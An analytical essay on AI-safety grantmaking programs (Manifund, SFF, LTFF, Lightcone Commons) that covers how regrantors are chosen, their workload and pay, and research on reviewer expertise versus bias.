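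As of June 2022, the Future Fund's 110 smallest regrants averaged about $18,000, and legal advice could use up a good part of that. If asked to return the money, a recipient who had already spent it on rent or a research assistant would have had to find it somewhere else. The regrantors who chose these recipients had never owned the money, so they had no grant to give back. The risk passed from the donor to the people least able to investigate FTX or insure themselves against its failure.

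The Future Fund's screening of regrants would not have revealed fraud at the company supplying the money. A regrant recipient could reduce the danger by keeping some of the grant in reserve, but this is hard when the grant covers only a few months' salary. An intermediary charity with its own reserves offers more protection, because it can negotiate with a bankruptcy estate on behalf of many small projects. But the charity may itself become insolvent if too much of its money came from one donor.

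A crash in AI shares would not have the same legal effect. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and AI company employees have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter on his questions put the chance of a drastic fall within two years at 10% or more, citing an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. Such a fall could stop new grants and leave recommendations unpaid. But if a donor was solvent when giving and did not intend to cheat creditors, the bankruptcy estate would have little basis for taking the money back. Unless there was intent to defraud, Section 548 also generally protects an individual's gifts to charities of up to 15% of the donor's income for the year.

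## How are these people chosen, and who are they?

Donors and charities can reject a part-time grantmaker's advice, but they usually follow it, so it matters a lot whom they ask. Manifund considers this choice the most important one that it and its donors make in regranting. Most programs invite people to these roles. Among the programs still running, only Manifund's takes applications.

### Routes in

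The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) appointed the first committee of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2018. The LTFF has since closed, and its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, recruits employees instead. It had advertised for an associate program officer by November 2026, when Manifund updated its funder bulletin.

When Manifund launched its regranting program in 2023, an anonymous donor who gave $1.5 million nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, $400,000 each. Manifund's staff chose the people who got $50,000. They also took applications, and planned to give some applicants a budget and others only a public profile for raising their own money. Manifund's website still links to an application form, and people can also ask to join as self-funded regrantors. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says the staff most want to hear from people whose networks other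 funders don't cover.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draws up a list of candidates with each round's funders and invites recommenders from it. People can't apply, but outsiders can suggest names. Before the 2026 round, SFF asked readers of the online forum LessWrong for candidates. It wanted people who had worked on free speech or on breaking up concentrations of power for the Freedom Track, and people who had fought discrimination or AI monopolies for the Fairness Track.

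The process for choosing speculators is even less public. Jaan Tallinn or one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers picks them, and the fund describes them only as "trusted individuals".

At Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka personally selects the evaluators, though funders can also bring their own. *Lightcone Commons* named ten people Habryka hoped to recruit. By November 1, two of them, the blogger Scott Alexander and the researcher Richard Ngo, had joined. A newcomer may find it easier to start as a direct grantor, because any funder can give a budget to anyone. Direct grantors can then offer their services to the platform's other funders.

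### Taste, deal flow and hustle

Manifund has published the most detailed criteria. In 2026 it wrote that a good regrantor has at least one, and preferably more, of "taste, dealflow, and hustle".

*Taste* means good judgement about projects and people. The usual evidence is that someone backed a project early and it later did well. Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors in 2026 includes Linchuan Zhang, a former LTFF manager who made an early grant to Manifold Markets, and Ivan Bercovich, the first investor in Pangram, which makes software that detects AI-written text. Manifund admits it may be biased about Zhang, since its founder also co-founded Manifold Markets. One early success is weak evidence, because someone who backs 50 projects will probably find a good one by luck. A fairer test would count all of a candidate's bets, including the failures.

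*Deal flow* can come from a job or a circle of friends. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, meets promising researchers by mentoring them. Manifund thinks managers tend to come across more leads than researchers. It also tries to cover different cities, subjects and AI companies. The best evidence of deal flow would be a record of finding good projects before other funders heard of them.

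*Hustle*, which Manifund's 2025 criteria called capacity, is the willingness to go out and find grants. If someone has held a budget before, the simplest evidence of hustle is whether they spent it. Manifund would like regrantors to work at least five hours a month, but it thinks very busy people can still do well if their jobs bring them good opportunities. There is some reason for caution about this, because three of the first ten regrantors it announced for 2025 (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) made none of the grants that Manifund lists from April 2025 to June 2026.

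In 2025 Manifund also preferred people without easy access to other funding, and it mostly avoided professional grantmakers. It made an exception for O'Gara, who worked at Longview Philanthropy, because Longview rarely considered grants of less than $200,000. By 2026 it was keen to invite staff from Longview, Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic, who often see projects that are too small or too strange for their employers.

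### The rosters

The table sorts the people on six rosters by main occupation. The categories are rough, because many people have several jobs and some profiles are out of date. In November 2026 Manifund's directory still listed Joel Becker at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, although Becker had moved to Anthropic.

| Main occupation | Manifund 2023 | Manifund 2025 | Manifund 2026 (wish list) | SFF 2024 | SFF 2025 | Lightcone Commons 2026 |
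|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leading an organization | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Technical research elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy, ethics or strategy | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Writing or broadcasting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anonymous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 |

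The 2023 column covers the 16 people at the top of an early Manifund directory, who appear to be the 14 regrantors Manifund launched with and two who joined later. The 2025 column combines the ten announced regrantors with five others who gave more than $100 that cycle. Not everyone on Manifund's 2026 wish list has agreed to be a regrantor. "Other" includes investors, students, program managers and professional grantmakers.

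Heads of organizations outnumber technical researchers on every list, but many of these leaders have technical knowledge from earlier work as researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, has a doctorate in machine learning and runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Employees of the three leading AI companies appear only on Manifund's lists, although some of the SFF's anonymous recommenders could also work at those companies.

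Leaving out the wish list and adding ten known LTFF managers gives 56 different people. At least seven have worked for more than one of the four programs:

- Zvi Mowshowitz: Manifund, the SFF and Lightcone Commons
- Scott Alexander and Nate Soares: the SFF and Lightcone Commons
- Richard Ngo: Manifund and Lightcone Commons
- Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh: the LTFF and Lightcone Commons
- Adam Gleave: the LTFF and Manifund

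Six of these seven are among Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators, so the newest program relies heavily on people the older ones had chosen. Programs also choose some of their own people again. Three of the six recommenders whom the SFF named in 2024 returned in 2025, and 15 of the 34 people on Manifund's wish list had already been its regrantors.

Some of these people have closer ties than a count of names shows. Soares and Malo Bourgon, both recommenders in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the Lightcone evaluator Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Two of Manifund's 2025 regrantors worked at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, and two other people on the 2026 wish list work there.

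### Anonymous grantmakers

Fewer recommenders are staying anonymous. Six of the twelve were anonymous in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), compared with three in 2025 and two in 2026. Many speculators have also stayed anonymous.

Anonymity protects people from applicants who might lobby them or resent a rejection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, MIRI received $1.61 million while two of its leaders were recommenders. The fund named both, so anyone can see that they served on the Main Track, which directed only $46,000 to MIRI. The Freedom Track directed the other $1.56 million. The two could still have had informal influence, but the public can't make even this check for the round's three anonymous recommenders.

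The SFF lets recommenders publish their own valuations if they conceal the identities of anonymous colleagues. It also discourages people from using these documents to identify those colleagues. Lightcone Commons allows pseudonyms, but Habryka is less likely to choose someone who wants one. New funders are also less likely to trust an evaluator whose other work they can't look up.

### Does fame count for too much?

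In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a volunteer fundraiser for AI safety groups praised several of Manifund's regrantors but thought Manifund paid too much attention to people's public profiles and should ask whether candidates understood how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The choices the reviewer disliked included Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose writing the reviewer blamed for encouraging a race to build powerful AI, and Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the economy.

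Manifund replied that it is less pessimistic about AI than the critic and that people should judge regrantors by their grants. It thought Aschenbrenner's only grant was good and said Besiroglu had made none yet. Judging regrantors by their grants is a reasonable way to decide who gets a second budget, but it can't help decide who gets a first one. It also fails for regrantors who never make a grant, and Besiroglu had still made none by June 2026.

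The critic also complained that some of the best regrantors, including Ngo and Thomas Larsen, made few grants. Both made only a few in the 2025 cycle, but the totals were not small. Larsen gave $100,000 in five grants and Ngo gave $120,000 in three.

Manifund mainly protects against choosing the wrong people at first by starting them with small budgets. The larger of two plans in its *Regranting in 2026* gives newcomers a quarter of what proven regrantors get. The later wish list proposes $50,000 for everyone on it, which would cost $1.7 million. This would limit the loss from a poor choice to $50,000, but a proven regrantor like Nanda would start with much less than under the earlier plan.

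### A narrow circle

In 2023 an anonymous commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Rachel Weinberg, who was building its website and had recently married its founder, Austin Chen. Chen had also given himself a budget. He replied that they both needed to use the site as regrantors to improve it, and that he had told the main donor in advance. Weinberg, who had not wanted the role at first, agreed that the choice looked bad.

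Another commenter suggested that $10,000 would be enough to test the site, and that budgets of this size could also be used to try out new grantmakers. Chen thought $10,000 was too little because a single grant could use it up. A grant that pays a salary could, but four of Ryan Kidd's grants in the 2025 cycle were for less than $1,000 each, mostly to send someone to a conference. A $10,000 trial could show whether a newcomer finds good projects of that kind, and Manifund could run several trials with the money from one ordinary budget.

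Other commenters pointed out that the 2023 group came mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area. Weinberg was disappointed that even Britain was barely represented. One regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that living there had "basically no effect on what I choose to fund". Recruiting people from more countries may therefore not be enough if they all know the same researchers. Manifund's 2026 wish list has a category for people who would connect it to new fields, countries or age groups. The category contains one name, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, and Manifund acknowledges that it needs more.

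The SFF has done more to bring in outsiders. In 2024 it created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, each with its own recommenders, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The three Fairness Track recommenders directed $2.26 million that year. About 93% of it went to nine organizations that received nothing from recommenders on the other two tracks, including university groups at Brown and Berkeley. Some of the other recommenders may have liked these groups but left them for the Fairness Track to fund. Still, the figure suggests that choosing different recommenders changed which projects got money.

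### When a recommender is a poor choice

Recommenders sometimes doubt one another's judgement. In 2026, Zach doubted that of an experienced colleague whose curves seemed to contain a basic mistake. Inviting people back is therefore not a reliable way to get good recommenders.

The SFF's main answer is that funders can ignore anyone they distrust. This limits the damage from a bad choice if the funder notices the problem, but it also lets funders ignore the outsiders the fund made an effort to find. Fairness Track recommenders made up a quarter of the group in each of the last three main rounds, but they directed 12% of the money in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 13% in 2026.

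## Is it better to rely on working researchers than on full-time grantmakers?

Nearly everyone in these roles has another job. The LTFF's managers thought this made them better at judging grants, because they did the same kinds of work as the fund's applicants, and the manager who announced the fund's closure still defended the idea. Many people in AI safety were calling for more "grantmaking capacity" to handle the money they expected from AI company employees. The manager doubted that a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought it mattered more whether people could notice important considerations that others underrated and act on them. The manager also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this ability.

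The manager didn't dispute that dedicated staff help with small grants. The case for practitioners is therefore about knowing what to fund, and employees may still be better at administering grants.

Oliver Habryka goes further. He told Chen that grantmaking doesn't benefit from specialization, because people who do it full-time lose direct experience of the work they judge. He thinks Coefficient Giving used to avoid this problem, because many of its grantmakers also did research and published their ideas, but no longer does. Habryka runs a competing way for donors to give, so he isn't a neutral critic. But he applies the same standard to part-timers and thinks recommenders should stick to subjects they understand. This limits the argument for practitioners, since someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks may know no more about arms control treaties than a foundation employee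 does.

### The first $100,000

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, which could be true even if part-timers are no better at judging projects. Everyone's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so a professional with a large budget eventually runs out of excellent projects and funds weaker ones. Someone with a small budget can fund the two or three best projects they know and stop.

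A simple formula shows how this works. Let *q* be the value of a grantmaker's best dollar, *N* the total cost of all the worthwhile projects they know about, and *B* the amount they spend. If they fund the best projects first and quality falls in a straight line, the value of their last dollar is

*q* × (1 − *B*/*N*).

The table applies the formula to three invented grantmakers.

| Grantmaker | Best dollar (*q*) | Worthwhile projects known (*N*) | Spending (*B*) | Last dollar |
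|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 10 | $30M | $25M | 1.7 |
| Part-timer | 4 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 2.7 |
| Professional with more leads | 10 | $50M | $25M | 5.0 |

The part-timer's best project is less than half as good as the professional's. Even so, the part-timer's $100,000 averages 3.3 units of good per dollar, about twice the average for the first professional's last $100,000.

The result depends heavily on which good projects each grantmaker knows about. If the professional knows of $50 million in good projects, as in the last row, the professional's last dollar does more good than the part-timer's best dollar. The result also requires the part-timer to know about projects that the professional has missed rather than rejected.

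Review quality matters less in this example. A part-timer who chose at random from the $300,000 list would still average 2 per dollar, more than the first professional gets from their last dollar. But the formula assumes every project on the list is worthwhile, and drawing up such a list takes judgement. The formula also leaves out harmful projects and the cost of checking and paying each grant, which is proportionally larger for small grants.

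The part-timer's advantage ends at about $175,000, after which their next dollar does less good than the professional's last one. The argument therefore supports giving small budgets to many people, but offers little reason to let any of them become a large funder.

The argument also doesn't show that the extra people should be part-timers, because a newly hired program officer would also have a first $100,000 to give away. Manifund's second argument is that foundations struggle to grow because hiring, management, training and trust all take time, while it is easier to give someone a budget and increase it if they do well. This argument is weaker if organizations with paid staff can expand quickly, and one recently expanded very quickly.

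### What full-time staff can do

BlueDot Impact, the training organization, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, all but 27 of them in 2026, according to Manifund. The LTFF made about 820 grants in nine years. BlueDot's chief executive said in October that its staff had grown from 6 to 20 in six months and would reach about 50 within a year.

BlueDot is also fast. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. It decides on Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 in about 12 days. A Manifund regrantor can be as quick, but donors no longer need regrantors to get small sums out within a week.

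These figures measure volume and speed, not the quality of the choices. BlueDot's average grant is about $7,200, compared with $43,000 at the LTFF, and many of its grants are easy to judge. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the program's first 77 grants, which went mostly to people who had taken BlueDot's courses or helped teach them. Most paid for computing power or access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars at a time. An employee can approve such a request without deep knowledge of the research, especially if colleagues have already taught the applicant. It is harder to decide whether to fund someone to spend a year on an unproven theory.

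Full-time staff have other advantages that are harder to measure. They can follow grantees for years, negotiate over their plans, and ask for work that nobody has proposed. For example, in September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which looks for founders to start AI safety organizations from a list of ideas its staff want to see funded. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how developed the organization is. A regrantor with $100,000 can encourage a friend to start something, but can't promise to pay for it as it grows.

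*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a related argument that funds have advantages over donors who give alone. A team that has read thousands of applications and tracked the results can spot gaps in the field, coordinate with other funders and warn grantees about common mistakes. A regrantor working alone would also lack most of these advantages. But according to the announcement, staff who start from their own view of what should exist will miss projects they never thought to ask for, so the new fund takes applications from anyone.

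Permanent staff don't guarantee continuity. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November 1, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor on its website, and it had not announced any awards from two calls for proposals that it was due to decide that summer. Volunteers can leave too, as the LTFF's closure showed.

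The LTFF had concluded by 2023 that it needed more than volunteers, and advertised for a full-time chair. Its successor, which has a full-time head, wanted its associate program officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. Candidates needed to know AI safety well enough to have their own views on it, which is some of the knowledge the LTFF had found in practitioners. It is too early to say whether this works better. As of November 1, the fund gave a response time of six to eight weeks but warned on its application form that delays could be longer.

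### Do people close to the work judge it better?

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of practitioners and professional grantmakers in AI safety. Science funding has better evidence on the narrower question of how a reviewer's closeness to a project affects the decision.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of working scientists score these applications, and the NIH funds them largely in order of score. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

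Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would not have separated closeness to reviewers from quality. Each committee has permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To measure quality, she used citations to papers on the proposed topic that were published too soon for the grant to have affected them. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, so she could do this even for applications the NIH had rejected.

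Li found that committees favoured applicants who were close to their permanent members, but also judged those applicants' work better. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports that having a close permanent member also made a committee over 50% more sensitive to the quality of the application. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like strangers, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

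The estimate barely changed in the final version. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss at around 3%. In the abstract of the published paper, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li writes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" dominate the harm from bias. So close reviewers are worth having, but the net gain is small.

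The gain could be larger or smaller in AI safety. It could be larger because Li only compared practitioners who were closer to an applicant's work with practitioners who were further from it, and a program officer may know less than either group. It could be smaller because regrantors may have mentored applicants or shared an office with them. Those ties are stronger than citing someone's paper, so favouritism may be stronger too. An NIH committee also has at least 25 members, who can outvote a colleague's favourite, while a regrantor who decides alone can act fully on both inside knowledge and favouritism.

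Li also warned that if a field looks like a club, talented outsiders may never try to enter it. Her estimate leaves out this effect, which matters in a field whose programs keep choosing the same people to judge grants.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment whose results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the university's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Some evaluators had published on these diseases, while others had no connection with them. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. To measure how far each proposal was from an evaluator's own work, the team compared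 its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

The closest evaluators were the harshest, scoring a proposal about one point lower on a scale from 1 to 10 than the most distant evaluators did. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reported on another study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

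Anonymity may explain why Li found that reviewers favoured work in their own area, while Boudreau's team found that they judged it more harshly. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it with colleagues, so they could help people or fields they liked. Boudreau's evaluators saw only the idea, and those who knew the subject probably noticed more of its flaws. Regrantors are in the same position as the NIH reviewers, because they nearly always know who is asking for money and often know them well.

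The LTFF's scale was about as wide as the experiment's, and its managers raised the average score needed for funding from 2.5 to 2.9 to save money. If they behaved like these medical researchers, the choice of who scored an application could have mattered more than that change.

### Do experts recognize unusual ideas?

The LTFF manager valued practitioners mainly for noticing what others underrate. Boudreau and colleagues tested something close to this, measuring a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and other features, they found that the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel one. Specialists penalized novelty about as much as outsiders did.

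This finding is weaker than the one about distance. It comes from only 689 of the scores, and without the adjustments the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The team could randomize who evaluated each proposal but not how novel it was, so the most novel ideas may have been worse. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, treats the result as a pattern in how people evaluate, not as proof that novelty lowers scores.

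Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that being close to a subject makes people more open to unusual work. At most, it supports letting individual practitioners make grants alone, so that an unusual proposal can be funded by one well-informed person who likes it, even if most reviewers give it low scores.

### What regrantors knew

Some of Manifund's early grants show how inside knowledge can help. In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and three other regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to start Timaeus. The group uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how neural networks develop during training. A generalist could have checked the founders' references, but would have struggled to judge whether this mathematics was likely to help with AI safety.

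Specialist knowledge mattered less in Joel Becker's $7,200 grant to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness. Long was unsure whether to ask for money, a hesitation that would never have appeared in an application. Becker found it "preposterous", because Long had good contacts at AI companies and experiments almost ready to run, and needed little more than a desk and access to a model. Becker wasn't an expert on AI consciousness, and didn't join METR's research staff until 2025. A program officer who had the same conversation with Long could have made the same grant.

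In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to write 3,600 questions that test AI models for knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Hendrycks was well placed to judge whether researchers needed such a test, but he also had a personal interest in the project because he was an author of the resulting paper. Li found the same mixture of knowledge and favour, but in this case there was no committee to balance it.

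Regrantors don't always find projects first. Hubinger, Tristan Hume and Marcus Abramovitch gave $335,000 to Apollo Research in late 2023, after it had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF. Regrantors also sometimes fund work outside their expertise. Hubinger and Becker supported ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology that was then run part-time on $35,000 a year. Manifund chose all these examples from grants it considers great successes, so they illustrate how inside knowledge can help but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

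### Dividing the work

A funder can use a researcher's knowledge without giving the researcher a budget. Boudreau's review of 52 published experiments on peer review describes one at three medical journals owned by the BMJ. The experimenters randomly assigned 400 review articles to either normal peer review or normal review plus a librarian who specialized in literature searches. Editors could ignore the librarians, but they were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject articles in the librarian group. Some of this increase may have come from having an extra critic of any kind, but the result still suggests that generalists act on specialist advice.

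Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at removing unacceptable work than at ranking good work. If the same is true of grants, staff could screen out weak applications and handle routine requests, then ask researchers about the technical proposals that remain. That would save researchers' time for cases where their knowledge could change the decision. But an adviser who only answers questions won't bring in someone like Long, who hadn't applied. Funders also need people who look for projects, and a small budget gives those people a reason to do it.

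Funders already mix the two approaches. Schmidt Sciences has employees run its AI safety program, with an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Percy Liang. In September 2026, Coefficient handed over its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, whose staff were already making many similar grants. Lowe Lundin, the full-time head of the Transformative AI Fund, is also one of Lightcone Commons' 15 part-time evaluators.

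## How much time does the work take, and what happens when time runs short?

A researcher's knowledge improves a grant decision only if they have time to read the application. Several programs now receive far more applications than they did in 2020.

### Minutes per application

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grew from 211 in 2020, about 42 for each of its five managers, to 878 in the year to March 2023. Asya Bergal, then its chair, wrote in 2023 that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week and that the figure might be falling. Austin Chen wrote in undated notes, marked "almost no fact checking yet", that the volunteers worked about 10 hours a month. If so, five volunteers together worked about a third as many hours as one full-time employee.

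The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks each recommender for about 30 hours per round. Zvi Mowshowitz has consistently spent more, sometimes several times as much. The table shows the hours for each role divided by the number of applications.

| Role | Hours | Applications | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF manager, 2022–23 | 150–500 a year | About 176, if five managers shared them | 51 minutes to 2 hours 51 minutes |
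| SFF recommender, 2026 | 30 a round | More than 200 | Less than 9 minutes |
| Lightcone Commons evaluator, 2026 | At least 40–50 to start, plus 20–30 a round | As many as the evaluator chooses | Varies |
| Manifund regrantor, 2026 | 5 or more a month | No set number | Varies |

The nine-minute figure is too high for the SFF, because recommenders also attend meetings. In 2024 there were three or four, each lasting three hours. Suppose a recommender in 2026 worked 30 hours, spending 10 in meetings and two minutes skimming each of 200 applications. That would leave about 13 hours for the 50 applications on which each recommender had to form an opinion, or 16 minutes each. With 90 hours, a recommender would have nearly an hour and a half for each.

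Recommendations in the 2026 round averaged about $5 million per recommender, or $175,000 for each of the 30 hours. Mowshowitz noted that a recommender may be allocating as much money as they will earn in their life, and asked how much time anyone would really spend on that. He limits his own hours because grantmaking would take time from his writing, which he thinks is why funders trust his judgement.

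Recommenders cope by relying on quick signals. In 2024, Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications. He read most of them once, looked at some of the linked documents, and decided that these applications were unlikely to be good enough. He spoke to a few applicants by phone, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. He compared the work to "blitz chess". He felt most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive accomplishment. He had no doubt that relying on these signals put outsiders at a disadvantage, and he apologized to those whose projects he might have supported after more investigation.

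Large funding requests also slowed the work. Mowshowitz had written in 2021 that the S-process rewarded them, and in 2024 many groups asked for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the applications an extra time to correct for this.

By 2026 he had better software and extensive notes, but he still couldn't keep track of 200 applications and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". The procedures added to the strain because recommenders had to return to every application several times and do many small tasks on different days.

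Regrantors have no such queue. Manifund wants them to look for grants, but they don't have to answer every applicant. This keeps the workload manageable, though applicants no regrantor notices may never learn why they weren't funded.

### What the work pays

Most of the LTFF's managers were volunteers. Lightcone Commons instead pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them. It had 15 evaluators and expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. If all that money went through the evaluators, each would handle about $3 million on average and earn about $60,000.

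The average fee works out to $750 to $1,000 an hour for someone who works the minimum of 60 to 80 hours in a first round, and $200 an hour for someone who works 300 hours. Lightcone Commons says on its website that the fees will not quite match industry salaries but are "better than almost anything else in the nonprofit space". However, funders choose whom to follow only after the evaluators have done much of the work, so an evaluator whom no funder trusts could work 60 hours without pay.

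The fee should make it easier to recruit busy people, and it gives them a reason to explain their choices well enough for funders to follow them. It also has three less welcome effects:

- **It rewards spending.** An evaluator who advises a funder to keep $1 million because the remaining projects are weak gives up $20,000.
- **It makes small grants poorly paid.** The fee on $3 million is the same whether the evaluator recommends three grants or a hundred, but a hundred take much longer to assess.
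- **It rewards agreeing with rich funders.** An evaluator earns more by persuading one person with $10 million than ten people with $100,000 each.

Funders can counter these effects because they see the evaluators' reasoning and can withdraw their money. Lightcone is less well placed to counter them because its own 3% fee also rises with the amount granted. Paying evaluators a flat sum per round would remove the reward for granting more, but would pay careless evaluators as much as careful ones.

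Volunteering also takes time away from other work. In July 2026 Mowshowitz planned to publish a third edition of his annual guide to nonprofits, which any donor can read for free. By December he had not had time, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026). He didn't blame his grantmaking, but he had evaluated applications for two programs that year.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund fell behind

The LTFF originally ran three rounds a year, which suited part-timers because they could plan for a busy stretch and then return to their jobs. Bergal thought taking applications all year greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that other funders didn't see.

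It also brought more work. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* (2021) that the fund supported 34 grantees in roughly the second half of 2021. That was as many grants as it had made in all of 2020. In the year to March 2023 it made 263. Managers now had to work steady hours and track a separate deadline for every applicant, but had no boss to hold them to it.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 made things worse. More people applied, each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, and dealing with the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

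Managers kept leaving too, generally to focus on their main jobs. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time at the fund, and Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan each joined and then left. Hiring replacements slowed the fund down at first, because Bergal, the chair and second reader for most applications, had to spend much longer on those that inexperienced managers had investigated.

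EA Funds had told applicants to expect an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median wait was 29 days, so about half of applicants waited longer than four weeks. A few very long waits raised the average over the fund's whole history to 54 days. Bergal apologized and changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss urgent deadlines and to advise applicants to try other funders too.

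In September 2023 a critic named Ryan raised the delays with the managers online and called the malfunction "severe". He said that the two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, and that EA Funds still promised an answer in eight weeks on its website. He had also heard that applicants might have to send several emails after the deadline passed and then wait weeks more.

The managers disagreed about how bad this was. Linchuan Zhang apologized for the website and thought the criticism fair. Caleb Parikh agreed that the fund should be faster and set more accurate expectations, but had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the SFF and Longview. He noted that a mostly part-time team had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in the 16 months to April 2023. A commenter with experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that 80% of institutional funders take longer than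 two months.

Another reply blamed the delays on a fivefold rise in the number of grants. Ryan answered that this might excuse a couple of bad months, but not a problem that had lasted between eight months and two years. He proposed automatic deadline reminders, but the fund already had them, which suggests that the managers knew they were late but lacked the time to catch up. Zhang thought habit also played a part, since ignoring one deadline makes it easier to ignore the next.

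A large foundation can take six months to decide on a grant to an established charity without much harm. The LTFF's typical applicant was an individual deciding whether to leave a job or start a degree, so comparing the fund with other foundations makes its delays look less harmful than they were.

Bergal planned to step down in October 2023. In an update that year, EA Funds expected to have trouble replacing her. It had already struggled to recruit ordinary fund managers, especially technical researchers. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should take on grantmaking, and admitted that this made her less convincing when she asked them to.

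One former manager thought EA Funds should hire people with more time and less expertise, because the fund's managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or support. Another manager argued nearly the opposite when the fund closed, favoring practitioners. Both could be right about different applications, but the fund's most visible failure in 2023 was in responding to people, which requires time more than insight.

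Parikh ended up leading the fund himself. Chen's notes, written in 2024 or later, describe him as the current chair and the fund as still looking for a replacement. They mention that the fund had recently returned to rounds, which Bergal had favoured if it could not quickly hire more full-time staff. Parikh was still in charge when the fund closed in August 2026.

### Was the shortage one of time or of money?

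In 2022 the LTFF was short of time. Its funding threshold was at its lowest until that November, so it could afford a wide range of grants, but it was already struggling to answer everyone.

In 2023 the fund was short of both time and money, and the shortage of money took up managers' time. They held on to applications that would have passed the old threshold, in case donations arrived, and tried to place others with different funders. They deliberated longer over close decisions, and at least one put fundraising ahead of answering applicants. More money would therefore have shortened the delays even if nobody had worked longer hours. By December 21, 2023, donors had given enough to claim all $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered in matching funds.

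According to Manifund, the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth about $5 million to $6 million, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. Lack of money is a poor explanation for this decline. The fund still had $3.7 million when it closed in 2026, enough for three more years at the 2025 rate. Some of that may have arrived after 2025, but a fund desperate for money would not have had so much left.

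*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* cites the managers' competing work and the time they spent on legally awkward grants. These reasons explain more, and extra donations would not have fixed either problem.

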